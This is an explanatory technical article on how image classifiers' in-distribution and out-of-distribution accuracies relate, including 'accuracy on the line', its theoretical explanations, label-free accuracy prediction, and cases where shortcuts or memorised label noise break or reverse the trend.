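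### More than 3,000 classifiers

Miller and colleagues checked how far the pattern extends beyond ImageNet. Much of their testbed uses CIFAR-10, which has 32 × 32 pixel colour images in ten classes and takes little enough compute to train on over a thousand times. The testbed also includes practical tasks, such as identifying the building or land use in a satellite image from 62 categories. For this task, the training images date from 2002 to 2013, and the shifted score is accuracy on images from 2016 to 2018 in whichever world region the classifier does worst, usually Africa.

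These are some of the fits, all on the probit scale:

| Training data | Shifted test | Models | r² of the line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-collection of CIFAR-10 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pictures of the same classes from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
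| Rendered household objects | Other lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Camera traps, after pre-training on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera traps only | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Old methods such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours fall on the same lines as modern networks. The pattern is weaker for the camera-trap images, where pre-trained networks follow a separate line and the others scatter widely. The camera-trap scores are also noisy, because many species have ten or fewer pictures in the test.

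Miller and colleagues then separately varied the size of the classifiers, the regularisation (penalties that discourage overfitting) and the optimisation algorithm. They also tested networks after every epoch of training, and trained on random subsets of between 1% and 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images. These changes moved accuracy on both tests, but the points stayed on the original line, with an r² of 0.99 each time. Four other shifts, including the satellite images, gave the same result.

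The older theory can't explain this relationship because it only bounds the gap between the two accuracies, so it can't predict OOD accuracy precisely unless they are nearly equal. For models with about 80% accuracy on the original test, accuracy on ImageNet-V2 is about 11 points lower, yet the original accuracy predicts it to within about a point. Miller and colleagues conjecture that such prediction is possible for every classifier trained in the ordinary way (by minimising average error) on the original data alone, for the shift to V2 and a few others. Their testbed results are good evidence for the conjecture but don't prove it.

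### Does robustness fade during training?

The finding on training time seems to conflict with newer work. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, ran clean and damaged copies of the same pictures through a ResNet-18 at different stages of training and compared the network's internal signals. In the first layers, the signals for the two copies were most similar early in training and became less similar as training continued. In deeper layers, the similarity did not decline.

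Freezing the first layers of a ResNet-50 early in training, while the rest kept learning, raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%. Resetting the first layers to an earlier state partway through training raised it to 43.1%.

I don't think these results contradict each other.

Yang and colleagues measured the signals in a few layers, while Miller and colleagues measured the accuracy of whole networks. A network can become more accurate on both clean and shifted pictures while its first layers grow more sensitive to noise, as long as the later layers make up for it. The gains from freezing and resetting do look like departures from a trend line, but they come from changing the training procedure, which often lowers ordinary accuracy. When added to a standard augmentation method called AutoAugment, either change lowered it by about two points. The gains are also on synthetic damage,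 where augmentation had already worked well. Yang and colleagues tested damaged copies of V2 but give no scores for V2 itself, and they limit their explanation to low-level corruptions.

Other work does conflict with the finding. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes an experiment with handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading clue to the class. When many training labels were also wrong and the networks trained long enough to fit them, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. When training stopped earlier, the networks followed the usual line. Lin and Heckel, whom Ponnock cites, also observed that OOD accuracy can fall late in training. So training time moves a network along the line on the data that Miller and colleagues used, but not in every setting.

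### Harder pictures

The simplest explanation for the line is that the new test has a larger share of hard pictures. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) works this out for tests made up of easy and hard pictures. For example, hard pictures might make up 20% of the old test and 50% of the new one, and every classifier's error rate might be three times as high on hard pictures as on easy ones. A classifier with error rates of 10% on easy pictures and 30% on hard ones then has an error rate of 14% on the old test and 20% on the new one. A classifier with error rates of 20% and 60% has error rates of 28% on the old test and 40% on the new one. The new error rate is about 1.43 times the old one for every such classifier, so they all lie on a straight line.

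Recht and colleagues replace the two groups with a continuous scale. Each picture has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the probability that the classifier gets the picture right is Φ(s − τ). Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a probit value back into a share, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%. Within a test set, the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ².

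To get the classifier's accuracy, one averages Φ(s − τ) over the pictures. Φ(s − τ) is the probability that a standard normal random number Z is at most s − τ, or in other words that Z + τ is at most s. Since Z and τ are both normal, their sum is normal too, with mean μ and variance σ² + 1. Therefore

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)), and

probit(accuracy) = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1).

The same classifier has the same skill s on both tests. Solving for s on test 1 and inserting it into the formula for test 2 gives

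probit(acc₂) = u × probit(acc₁) + v,

with u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1).

This is a straight line on the probit scale, and it doesn't depend on s, so every classifier lies on it. For example, if the mean difficulty is 0 on the original test and 0.5 on the new one, with a variance of 1 on both, then u = 1 and v = −0.5 / √2 ≈ −0.354.

| Original accuracy | Skill s | Probit of original accuracy | Probit after the shift | New accuracy | Loss (points) |
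| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 0.74 | 0.524 | 0.171 | 56.8% | 13.2 |
| 80% | 1.19 | 0.842 | 0.488 | 68.7% | 11.3 |
| 90% | 1.81 | 1.282 | 0.928 | 82.3% | 7.7 |

Every classifier moves down by the same distance on the probit scale, but the better ones lose fewer percentage points. This matches V2, where the slope in plain accuracies is above 1. The invented difficulties also give accuracies close to the real ones. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) fitted a probit line to 50 ImageNet networks and got u = 0.946 and v = −0.309, which puts the same three classifiers at 57.4%, 68.7% and 81.7% on V2.

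The difficulty model therefore accounts for the line, the unchanged ranking and the smaller losses of better networks. It assumes that one number describes each picture and one number describes each classifier. A network that is unusually good at sketches and average at everything else can't exist under this assumption, so the model rules out effective robustness by construction. Recht and colleagues say it should not be taken as the true explanation. At this amount of shift, the model also predicts that a person who scores 95% on the original test will fall to about 90% on V2, but none of the five people whom Shankar and colleagues tested lost even one point. The model doesn't explain why the V2 pictures are harder for networks of this kind.

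### A shift in a random direction

Miller and colleagues derive a line from a different starting point, the data themselves. In their setting there are two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and a picture is a list x of d numbers. The pictures of class y scatter around the point yμ, where μ is now a list of d numbers too, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier has a list of weights θ and answers with the sign of θ·x, the weighted sum of the picture's numbers. The quantity yθ·x, which is positive when the answer is right, has mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ|θ|, so

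probit(acc_D) = θ·μ / (σ|θ|).

The shift replaces μ with αμ + βΔ and σ with γσ. The factor α weakens or strengthens the original difference between the classes, γ changes the amount of noise, and Δ is a random direction of length 1, which the shift adds with strength β. Inserting the new values gives

probit(acc_D′) = (α/γ) × probit(acc_D) + (β / (γσ)) × (θ·Δ / |θ|).

The first term is a line with slope α/γ. The second is each classifier's deviation from it, and its size depends on how well the weights happen to line up with Δ. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any fixed one, so the deviation is small. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

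|probit(acc_D′) − (α/γ) × probit(acc_D)| ≤ (β / (γσ)) × √(2 ln(2/δ) / d).

With β / (γσ) = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.136 for d = 100, which is about 5 percentage points near 50% accuracy. For d = 100,000 it is 0.0043, or less than 0.2 points.

This works only if the classifier is independent of Δ. Suppose that α = γ = 1 and that two classifiers both have 80% accuracy. If an adversary who has seen the first classifier points Δ directly against its weights, its accuracy falls to 63%, while the second stays at 80% if its weights are at right angles to Δ. Adversarial examples work in roughly this way, and networks with equal ordinary accuracy can differ enormously in their accuracy on them. Extra training data can have the opposite effect if they contain information about Δ, because the weights may then line up with Δ and put the classifier above the line.

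Miller and colleagues found some evidence for this on CIFAR-10. They tested networks trained on ImageNet, which contains the CIFAR-10 classes, on CIFAR-10 and its re-collection without further training. These networks had learned from neither dataset, and they followed a different line, closer to equal accuracy on both. Pre-trained networks that were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 followed the usual line.

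The theorem covers only linear classifiers, though nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the same line in a simulation. Unlike the difficulty model, it also doesn't allow for an offset. Its line always passes through 50% on both tests, while the fitted V2 line is 0.309 lower on the probit scale.

### Testing the theorem with noise

The Gaussian setting assumes that the data spread equally in all directions, or at least that the shift enlarges the spread by the same factor everywhere. It therefore makes a checkable prediction that classifiers with equal accuracy on the original test can differ under a shift that breaks this assumption. Suppose classifier A relies on a feature where the classes are 1 unit from the midpoint and the standard deviation is 1, and classifier B on a feature where both numbers are 0.1. Both have an accuracy of Φ(1) = 84%. Now add noise with a standard deviation of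 1 to every feature. A falls to Φ(1/√2) = 76%, while B falls to Φ(0.1/√1.01) = 54% because the noise is ten times its feature's original spread. If the noise had been proportional to each feature's own spread, both would have dropped to 76%.

Ordinary random noise on pictures is of the first kind. It is equally strong in all directions, whereas the pictures vary much more in some directions than in others (neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, for instance). Miller and colleagues therefore made two noisy versions of the CIFAR-10 test, one with ordinary noise and one with noise that has the same covariance (pattern of spread) as the CIFAR-10 pictures. Across the same models, r² was 0.44 with ordinary noise and 0.93 with the matched noise.

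That is a success for such a crude theory, because the noise was designed to test it. But 0.93 is lower than the 0.99 for fog, and the theory does not predict which natural shifts will produce a line. For V2 or the satellite images, nobody knows what α, γ or Δ would correspond to.

### Classifiers that solve the same pictures

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, start from the fact that networks tend to get the same pictures right, and make no assumption about the shape of the data. For each pair of classifiers, they measure the share of pictures that the less accurate one gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong. If two classifiers with 70% and 80% accuracy made errors independently, this share would be 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%. Among 66 ImageNet models, it was always below 9%, and it was below 5% for 76% of the pairs.

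In the extreme case, a more accurate classifier gets right every picture that a less accurate one does. If three such classifiers score 60%, 70% and 80% on the original test, the second solves an extra tenth of the pictures and the third solves another tenth. Their accuracies on a new test, plotted against the original ones, fall on a straight line if these two extra groups have changed in frequency by the same factor. But if the first group has grown to 40% of the pictures and the second has vanished, the accuracies could be 50%, 90% and 90%, which are far from a line. Similar classifiers therefore don't guarantee a linear trend unless the two tests are also close.

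Closeness here concerns only how common certain groups of pictures are on the two tests, where each group is defined by which of three classifiers get its pictures right. Mania and Sra checked all 274,560 such groups for the 66 models. Each group was between 0.69 and 1.38 times as common on V2 as on the original test, give or take less than one percentage point. This closeness alone is not enough to make accuracy on the original test predict accuracy on V2 either. If the classifiers' errors were independent, a shift of this size could change accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% to 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which would put the first classifier ahead of the second.

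Together, the two conditions force an approximate line. For classifiers at 60%, 70% and 80%, with the pairwise measure at 5% or less, some line passes within 4.2 points of all three. On the probit scale, all 66 real models are within about one point of the line, so the conditions explain why there is a rough line but only part of its precision. Two straight pieces on the ordinary scale fit almost as well as the probit line, so the probit scale may not be special. Mania and Sra also don't explain why networks are so similar. The cause could be the shared training data, the kinds of model people use, or something else.

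It is easy to build a classifier that breaks the pattern. Miller and colleagues suggest replacing some of the answers of a classifier on the line with random guesses. If the network from the difficulty table with 80% accuracy on the original test and 68.7% under shift guesses at random among the 1,000 classes half of the time, its accuracies fall to about 40% and 34.4%. The line predicts 27.2% under shift for an ordinary classifier at 40%, so the guessing network has an effective robustness of 7 points, even though guessing only made it worse. It breaks the assumptions because its errors fall on easy and hard pictures alike, while an ordinary 40% classifier mostly gets the hard ones wrong.

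### Predicting accuracy without labels

If ID and OOD accuracy are linearly related, a classifier's OOD accuracy can be calculated from its ID accuracy using the line's slope and offset. Finding these normally takes labelled pictures from the new source, which could be used to measure OOD accuracy directly. Baek and colleagues avoid the need for these labels by using agreement, the share of pictures for which two networks give the same answer, right or wrong.

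They plotted the agreement of pairs of networks on the original test against agreement on the shifted one. Where accuracy followed a line, agreement did too, and the two lines nearly coincided:

| Shift | Accuracy: slope, offset, r² | Agreement: slope, offset, r² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946, −0.309, 0.997 | 0.972, −0.274, 0.993 |
| Satellite images | 0.952, −0.163, 0.998 | 0.954, −0.121, 0.995 |
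| Tumour slides from a new hospital | 0.373, 0.046, 0.263 | 0.381, 0.075, 0.226 |

The simple version of the method fits the agreement line on unlabelled pictures and applies it to each network's known ID accuracy. For a network with 80% accuracy on ImageNet, the agreement line predicts 70.7% on V2, two points above the 68.7% given by the accuracy line. The method's average error on V2 is also two points. A refined version, which also uses each network's agreement with the others, did about equally well on V2. Its average error ranged from 0.3 to 3.9 points across the eight shifts with a clear line, and was about 5 points on the tumour slides and the camera traps, which have no clear line. The rival methods did worse on the tumour slides, most of them by a wide margin.

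Baek and colleagues had no theory for why the two lines coincide. The lines coincided only for neural networks; for older methods such as random forests, the agreement line had a different slope and offset. They also coincided for saved checkpoints from a single training run, so a user with only one network can still apply the method, though with a larger error (3.6 points on V2).

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten ways of predicting accuracy without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted data sets. It scored each method on how well it ranked the models, with a rank correlation that is 1 for the correct order and −1 for the reverse. These are the results for three of the better methods. The second counts how many answers a model gives with confidence above a threshold, and the third checks whether its answers stay the same when the picture changes slightly.

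| Test set | Agreement | Confidence threshold | Stability of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.845 |
| ObjectNet | 0.973 | 0.794 | 0.875 |
| ImageNet-C (highest severity) | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.790 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.926 | 0.742 | 0.859 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.838 | 0.961 | 0.846 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 0.654 | −0.095 | 0.556 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.197 | 0.503 | 0.818 |
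| Tumour slides from a new hospital | −0.637 | 0.296 | −0.513 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the methods work on synthetic corruptions and often fail on natural shifts. This is slightly too negative about agreement on the ImageNet variants, since agreement ranks models well on four natural ones. Its rank correlation of 0.996 on V2 is less impressive than it looks, though, because ordinary validation accuracy already ranks models almost perfectly there. Rank correlation also measures only whether the predicted accuracies are in the right order, not whether they are correct.

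The methods did worst when a classifier had learned a misleading cue. In one data set of faces, the task is to recognise blond hair. Most blond people in the training pictures are women, and classifiers confidently label blond men as not blond. None of the ten methods reached a correlation of 0.7 on this data set. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) attributes the weakness of such methods to their reliance on the tested model's own answers, which are biased under shift. It adds a more broadly trained model as a second source of evidence.

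On the tumour slides, a user who picked the network that agreement ranked highest would probably have got one of the worse ones. The user would have had reason to doubt the ranking, because the agreement plot's r², which can be computed without labels, was only 0.226 in the tests by Baek and colleagues.

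## When do gains in accuracy fail to carry over?

Picking the model with the highest validation accuracy almost always gives one of the best models on ImageNet-V2's new images. The same rule helps much less on tumour slides from a new hospital, and in some experiments it picks models that do worse under shift than models with lower validation accuracy.

### Tumour slides and wildlife cameras

Camelyon17-WILDS, the tumour dataset, has training patches from three hospitals and shifted test patches from another. Miller and colleagues trained many standard network designs on it from scratch, with different random seeds. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored from about 50%, which is chance on this two-class task, to 95% at the new hospital. The spread remained after they averaged ten training runs of each model, and pre-training on ImageNet did not make ID accuracy a better predictor of accuracy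 at the new hospital. Strong data augmentation narrowed the spread considerably but did not remove it.

Hospitals stain tissue before photographing it, and their stains and scanners differ. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains that traces of how some hospitals stain or collect their samples can help a classifier on those hospitals' slides and hurt it elsewhere. Researchers use the terms "spurious feature" and "shortcut" for a clue like this that goes with the right answer in the training data but not in general.

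A small calculation shows what shortcuts can do to the trend line. Suppose that a reliable clue, such as the shape of the cells, gives the right answer on a share r of pictures from any source. A shortcut, such as the colour of the stain, gives the right answer on a share s of pictures from the training source and a share s′ from the new one. A model that follows the shortcut on a random share w of the pictures, and the reliable clue on the rest, has

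ID accuracy = r + w(s − r), and

OOD accuracy = r + w(s′ − r).

Models that differ only in w lie on a line with slope (s′ − r) / (s − r). The table uses r = 80% and lists each model's ID accuracy, then its OOD accuracy.

| Shortcut right on old / new pictures | Never follows it | Follows it half the time | Always follows it | Trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% / 85% | 80 / 80 | 85 / 82.5 | 90 / 85 | Rising |
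| 80% / 50% | 80 / 80 | 80 / 65 | 80 / 50 | Vertical |
| 90% / 50% | 80 / 80 | 85 / 65 | 90 / 50 | Falling |

If the shortcut is more useful than the reliable clue on the old pictures, the line rises as long as the shortcut is still the more useful of the two on the new ones, even if it has become less useful than it was. Models also differ in how well they use the reliable clue, and using it better raises accuracy on both sets of pictures. A real scatter plot mixes the two effects. The plot for the tumour slides looks most like the second row, though the plot alone isn't proof that stain is the cause.

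Miller and colleagues also considered the possibility that the cause is similarity between patches from the same slide or hospital. A classifier that gets one patch wrong will probably get similar ones wrong too, so thousands of patches may carry no more information than a few dozen independent ones. They imitated this on CIFAR-10 by replacing images with altered copies of a small starting set. OOD accuracy varied much more when they did this to the test set than when they did it to the training set. This supports the explanation but doesn't show how much of the hospital spread comes from it.

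Wildlife cameras, in the dataset iWildCam-WILDS, are another exception. Pre-trained networks follow a different line from other networks there, and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, also changed the relationship for the pre-trained networks. Pre-training had no such effect on the satellite images, where fine-tuned networks stayed on the ordinary line. Miller and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that pre-training on ImageNet's many camera angles makes networks insensitive to viewpoint, which would help with a camera on a new tree but not with satellites that always point straight down.

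### 172 pairs of datasets

These exceptions could be rare. Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, looked for the pattern on a much wider range of data. They fine-tuned nine network designs, pre-trained on ImageNet, on one dataset at a time, using either all of its images or only 100 or 10 per class. Then they tested each network on held-out images from that dataset and on other datasets with the same classes, such as sketches of the objects in its photographs. They trained over 31,000 networks and compared 172 pairs of datasets.

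The pairs of ID and OOD datasets showed four patterns. For some pairs, ID and OOD accuracy rose together along a clear line. For others, such as the tumour slides, networks with nearly equal ID accuracy had very different OOD accuracy, so the points formed a vertical line. In a third group, every network did badly on the OOD data, however well it did on the ID data. In a fourth, the points formed a shapeless cloud.

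Wenzel and colleagues argue that the vertical lines don't appear merely because the original task was so easy that good and bad networks all scored close to 100%. If that were the reason, the better designs should have come out ahead on the shifted data in every pair, but the order of the designs looked largely random from one pair to the next.

They never saw a trend where accuracy under shift fell as ordinary accuracy rose, though. Of the measurements they could make on a single dataset, ordinary accuracy best predicted accuracy under shift. It did better than accuracy on corrupted images, resistance to adversarial examples, and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy). Once they had taken ordinary accuracy into account, the other measurements added little. They therefore advise practitioners to concentrate on ordinary accuracy.

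Their results also suggest that accuracy under shift follows ImageNet accuracy unusually closely on the ImageNet variants. Before fine-tuning, the networks' accuracy on common ImageNet shifts tracked their ImageNet accuracy almost perfectly. But robustness to those shifts was little better than ImageNet accuracy at predicting how well the fine-tuned networks would handle shifts in their new tasks.

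### Falling lines

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that accuracy under distribution shift can fall as in-distribution accuracy rises, and that earlier researchers missed this because of the models they chose to train.

Their main experiment used the tumour slides. They took ten networks that differed only in their random training seed and froze everything except the last layer. They then retrained the last layer of each network with ten seeds and for one to ten epochs, which made 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every network, classifiers with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. However, the range of ID accuracies was narrow, and some trends are visible only in enlarged plots.

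To cover a wider range, they trained 24 copies of the last layer together and added a penalty for being alike:

loss = classification loss + λ × Σ (g_i · g_j).

The vector g_i measures how strongly each feature of an image affects the answer of copy i. The sum runs over all training images and all pairs of copies. If two copies rely on the same features, their vectors point the same way and the product is large, so the penalty pushes the copies to use different features. Training with λ = 10 produced 24,000 more classifiers. As their ID accuracy increased, their OOD accuracy rose, peaked, and then clearly fell.

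When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the falling trends disappeared. The points instead formed a vertical line, much like the one Wenzel and colleagues had reported. The ten networks differ so much in accuracy at the new hospital that pooling them hides the trend within each. Studies that first discard every model with less than the best ID accuracy can't find a falling line, because the discarded models would form its upper end.

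One possible reply is that the clearest falling trend comes from models that people would not normally train. Nobody deploys a last layer trained with a penalty that pushes it away from 23 others, and Miller and colleagues' conjecture covers only classifiers trained in the ordinary way. The trade-off also isn't a hard limit. Teney and colleagues point out that the best published methods for these slides, which use extra knowledge about the task, beat both the highest ID and the highest OOD accuracy in their experiment.

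The reply works less well for Teney and colleagues' other experiments. They trained standard networks on five more datasets, using well-known methods without the penalty, and recorded both accuracies after every epoch. Four of the five datasets showed falling trends to some extent. One was Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds and the background usually matches the bird. The epoch with the best ID accuracy was often not the one with the best OOD accuracy. This affects ordinary practice, because everyone who trains a network has to decide when to stop. Teney and colleagues say they can't estimate how common the problem is.

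### Memorised mistakes

Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the trend. This happened in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, by Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, where networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit with a misleading colour was below five. The shifted test had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. When only a few training labels were wrong, ID and OOD accuracy still rose together.

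Sanyal and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 400 networks on satellite images, using a version of the dataset in which the region of the world is a misleading clue to what the image shows. They corrupted each label with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that reproduced all the corrupted labels, higher accuracy without distribution shift went with lower accuracy under it. The two accuracies rose together among networks trained on clean labels and, though less consistently, among networks that had stopped short of memorising the corrupted labels.

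A wrong label contradicts the features that determine the class, so a network can only reproduce it by using something else in the image, such as an odd patch of colour in one corner. Sanyal and colleagues use the term "nuisance features" for features that have no bearing on the class. On new images from the same source, the effects of small weights on many nuisance features roughly cancel out, but they add up under a shift that pushes many of those features in a harmful direction.

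Their theorem for linear classifiers puts a number on this. Let k be the number of nuisance features with non-zero weights, τ the smallest of those weights in size and M the largest. Let γ be the average push of the shift against the weights, σ the random variation in the shift, and C the largest score by which the classifier gets an image of the positive class right. If kτγ is greater than C, the probability that the shift turns a correct positive answer into a wrong one is at least

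1 − exp(−(kτγ − C)² / (2kσ²M²)).

For example, when τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 1, the bound is 0 with 20 nuisance features, 71% with 40 and 96% with 60.

More data doesn't necessarily help, because a larger training set with the same share of wrong labels contains more mistakes for the model to memorise. In a simulation with one useful feature and 299 nuisance features, larger training sets always raised ID accuracy, but they lowered OOD accuracy when some labels were wrong.

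Shortcuts without wrong labels did not reverse the trend in these experiments, but Teney and colleagues found falling trends without adding any wrong labels. Both results can be true if shortcuts differ in strength. In the digit test the colour clue grew weaker, and a clue that weakens a little leaves the trend rising, as in the first row of the table. The satellite experiment used far more label noise than most real datasets probably have, so it shows that memorised mistakes can reverse the trend but not that they often do.

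### Photographs from practice

The losses so far concern models tested on new data without adjustment. A hospital or a farm would normally fine-tune a model on its own pictures, so it would want to know whether a better ImageNet model is a better starting point. Fang and colleagues found that it mostly isn't for their six practical datasets. Among networks above 70% accuracy on ImageNet, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and task score ranged from 0.05 for satellite images to 0.44 for melanoma.

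A flat trend can also mean that a task has no room for improvement. That explains the satellite result, since every network above 60% on ImageNet already scored over 98.5%. It doesn't explain the result on eye photographs, where the task is to grade damage from diabetes. The score there measures agreement with clinicians' grades, with 1 being perfect, and the winners of a public competition reached 0.936. Fang and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's score by at least 0.03, to 0.896, by training it with larger images, more augmentation and extra data. A ResNet-152, which is more accurate on ImageNet, scored 0.890 with the same improvements. So the task had room for better models, but switching to a network with higher ImageNet accuracy did not provide the gain.

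An earlier study by Kornblith and colleagues had found that ImageNet accuracy predicts results on new tasks well. Fang and colleagues found that all twelve datasets in that study came from web searches, as ImageNet did. They also tested one of the twelve, CIFAR-10, with their own procedure and got the strong correlation again. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so neither the procedure nor a small number of classes explains why the two studies' results differ. They conjecture that progress on ImageNet carries over to other pictures from the web and less reliably to pictures taken for a particular purpose. The division isn't strict, since better ImageNet models did help somewhat on the camera-trap and protein images.

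In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) asked a similar question about household objects in different parts of the world. They used DollarStreet, with 38,000 photographs from 54 countries, and GeoDE, with 61,000 from six world regions. Households took and labelled the pictures. The researchers matched the classes to ImageNet's and ran 98 models with no further training.

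| Test set | Points gained per point of ImageNet accuracy | r² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.37 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet-R | 1.50 | 0.74 |
| ObjectNet | 1.46 | 0.90 |
| DollarStreet | 0.53 | 0.93 |

Accuracy on DollarStreet rises reliably with ImageNet accuracy, and the linear trend is clearer than for ImageNet-Sketch. But the gains are only about a third as large as on the three variants furthest from ImageNet. Judging progress by the variants would therefore overstate how well models recognise soap or stoves around the world.

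The gain was also uneven across regions. On DollarStreet, accuracy on European photographs improved at almost twice the rate of accuracy on African ones, and the gap between the two regions more than tripled from the weakest models to the strongest. Part of that increase is unavoidable, because a model that gets few pictures right anywhere can't have a large gap. The change is smaller among decent models. The gap between the best and worst regions averaged 14.5 points for ResNets and was 17.0 for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE, the regions improved at similar rates, and the corresponding gaps were 5.0 and 6.5 points. The gap didn't close on either dataset as models improved. In early experiments, retraining only a model's last layer on more representative pictures cut the gap by more than two thirds on both datasets, so the choice of training data probably causes much of the gap.

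### Rankings that depend on the strength of the shift

Most test sets contain a shift at one fixed strength. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, used an image generator to vary the strength continuously. They trained small add-ons to the generator that gradually change a picture, for example by adding snow or making it more cartoon-like, while keeping the object mostly the same. Their set has 192,168 images covering 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts, eight of style and six of weather, at five strengths. Automatic filters removed pictures that no longer showed the right object, and in a user study about 1% of the remaining ones were still wrong.

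Dünkel and colleagues ran more than 40 classifiers on these images and ranked them by how much accuracy they lost. For cartoons, the ranking stayed the same at every strength. For paintings, a standard vision transformer lost less accuracy than the other designs at low strength but more at high strength. Models failed gradually as snow increased, whereas many failed suddenly on cartoons, at about the same strength. They suggest that the models may have started to classify the cartoons as "comic book", an ImageNet class. Higher accuracy on ordinary images also did not guarantee greater robustness. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, was more accurate on those images than DeiT3, a transformer with a newer training recipe, but DeiT3 was more robust on average.

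These changes in rank are weaker evidence against the trend line than they may seem. Many of the networks have similar ID accuracy, so small deviations from the line can reorder them. Dünkel and colleagues also counted two models as different whenever their one-standard-error ranges did not overlap, which happens fairly often by chance, and they ranked models by lost accuracy rather than by accuracy under shift. They acknowledge that some failures may come from quirks of the generated pictures rather than from the snow or the paint. The results do show that comparing two designs at a single strength of shift can be misleading.

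### Is a clean line a sign of a weak test?

In the first row of the shortcut table, the model that always follows the shortcut scores best on both tests. A researcher who saw only that scores on the two tests rise together might conclude that shortcuts are harmless, but the test contained no pictures on which the shortcut misleads.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make this argument in general form in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*. They derive conditions under which a shift can reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that a strong positive line should not appear when those conditions hold. They find such a line in most of the widely used datasets they check, including some from WILDS, and call these datasets misspecified for testing robustness to spurious features. Ordinary training often beats specialised methods on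 them, which Salaudeen and colleagues attribute to the datasets because they don't expose the problem those methods are meant to fix.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses chest X-rays to illustrate the danger. Many training images of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A classifier that relies on the tube does well on similar images but misses collapsed lungs in untreated patients. If the test hospital's X-rays also show tubes, a network that relies on them more will score higher on both tests.

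The argument is right about what a line can't show, but "misspecified" applies to only one purpose. The line on ImageNet-V2, for example, is useful evidence about overfitting to the old images. Users can also rely on it to choose a model if their new pictures differ from the old ones in the same way V2's do.

OOD accuracy may rise with ID accuracy across a whole test set but fall on part of it. Suppose one network scores 60% on one half of the shifted pictures and 50% on the other, and a network with higher ID accuracy scores 55% and 75%. The average rises from 55% to 65%, though the second network does worse on the first half. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a search method, OODSelect, to find such groups of pictures in common benchmarks. The search found coherent groups, sometimes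 more than half of the shifted test set, in which higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. Any such search will find some pictures that good networks happen to get wrong, so small groups are weak evidence, but a group that makes up half the test set is much harder to attribute to chance.

Tests built around shortcuts do not rank methods consistently either. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published scores for methods meant to stop networks from using shortcuts. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. They recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the intended problem, judged by how much the shortcut adds to the difficulty of the task.

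### Which shifts keep the line

The size of the shift seems to matter, but it can't be the whole explanation. Teney and colleagues suggest that it determines the relationship, with small shifts such as V2 giving a rising line, larger ones giving vertical or falling trends, and extreme ones leaving every model close to failure. But in the noise experiment on CIFAR-10, noise of similar strength gave a tight line or a loose one depending on its pattern, and photographs from homes in 54 countries kept a clear line even though they differ a good deal from ImageNet's.

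The kind of change better explains when gains carry over. The line holds well for newly collected web photographs, artificial fog and satellite images from later years, where the new pictures seem to be harder for all networks in much the same way. It weakens or reverses when an easily learned clue in the training data no longer predicts the label and networks differ in how much they use it. Stain colour, bird backgrounds and digit colour are such clues. Training can also move models off the line, as it did for camera-trap networks trained first on ImageNet and satellite networks that memorised wrong labels. ImageNet-A is a separate case, since its bend comes from the way its makers filtered the pictures.

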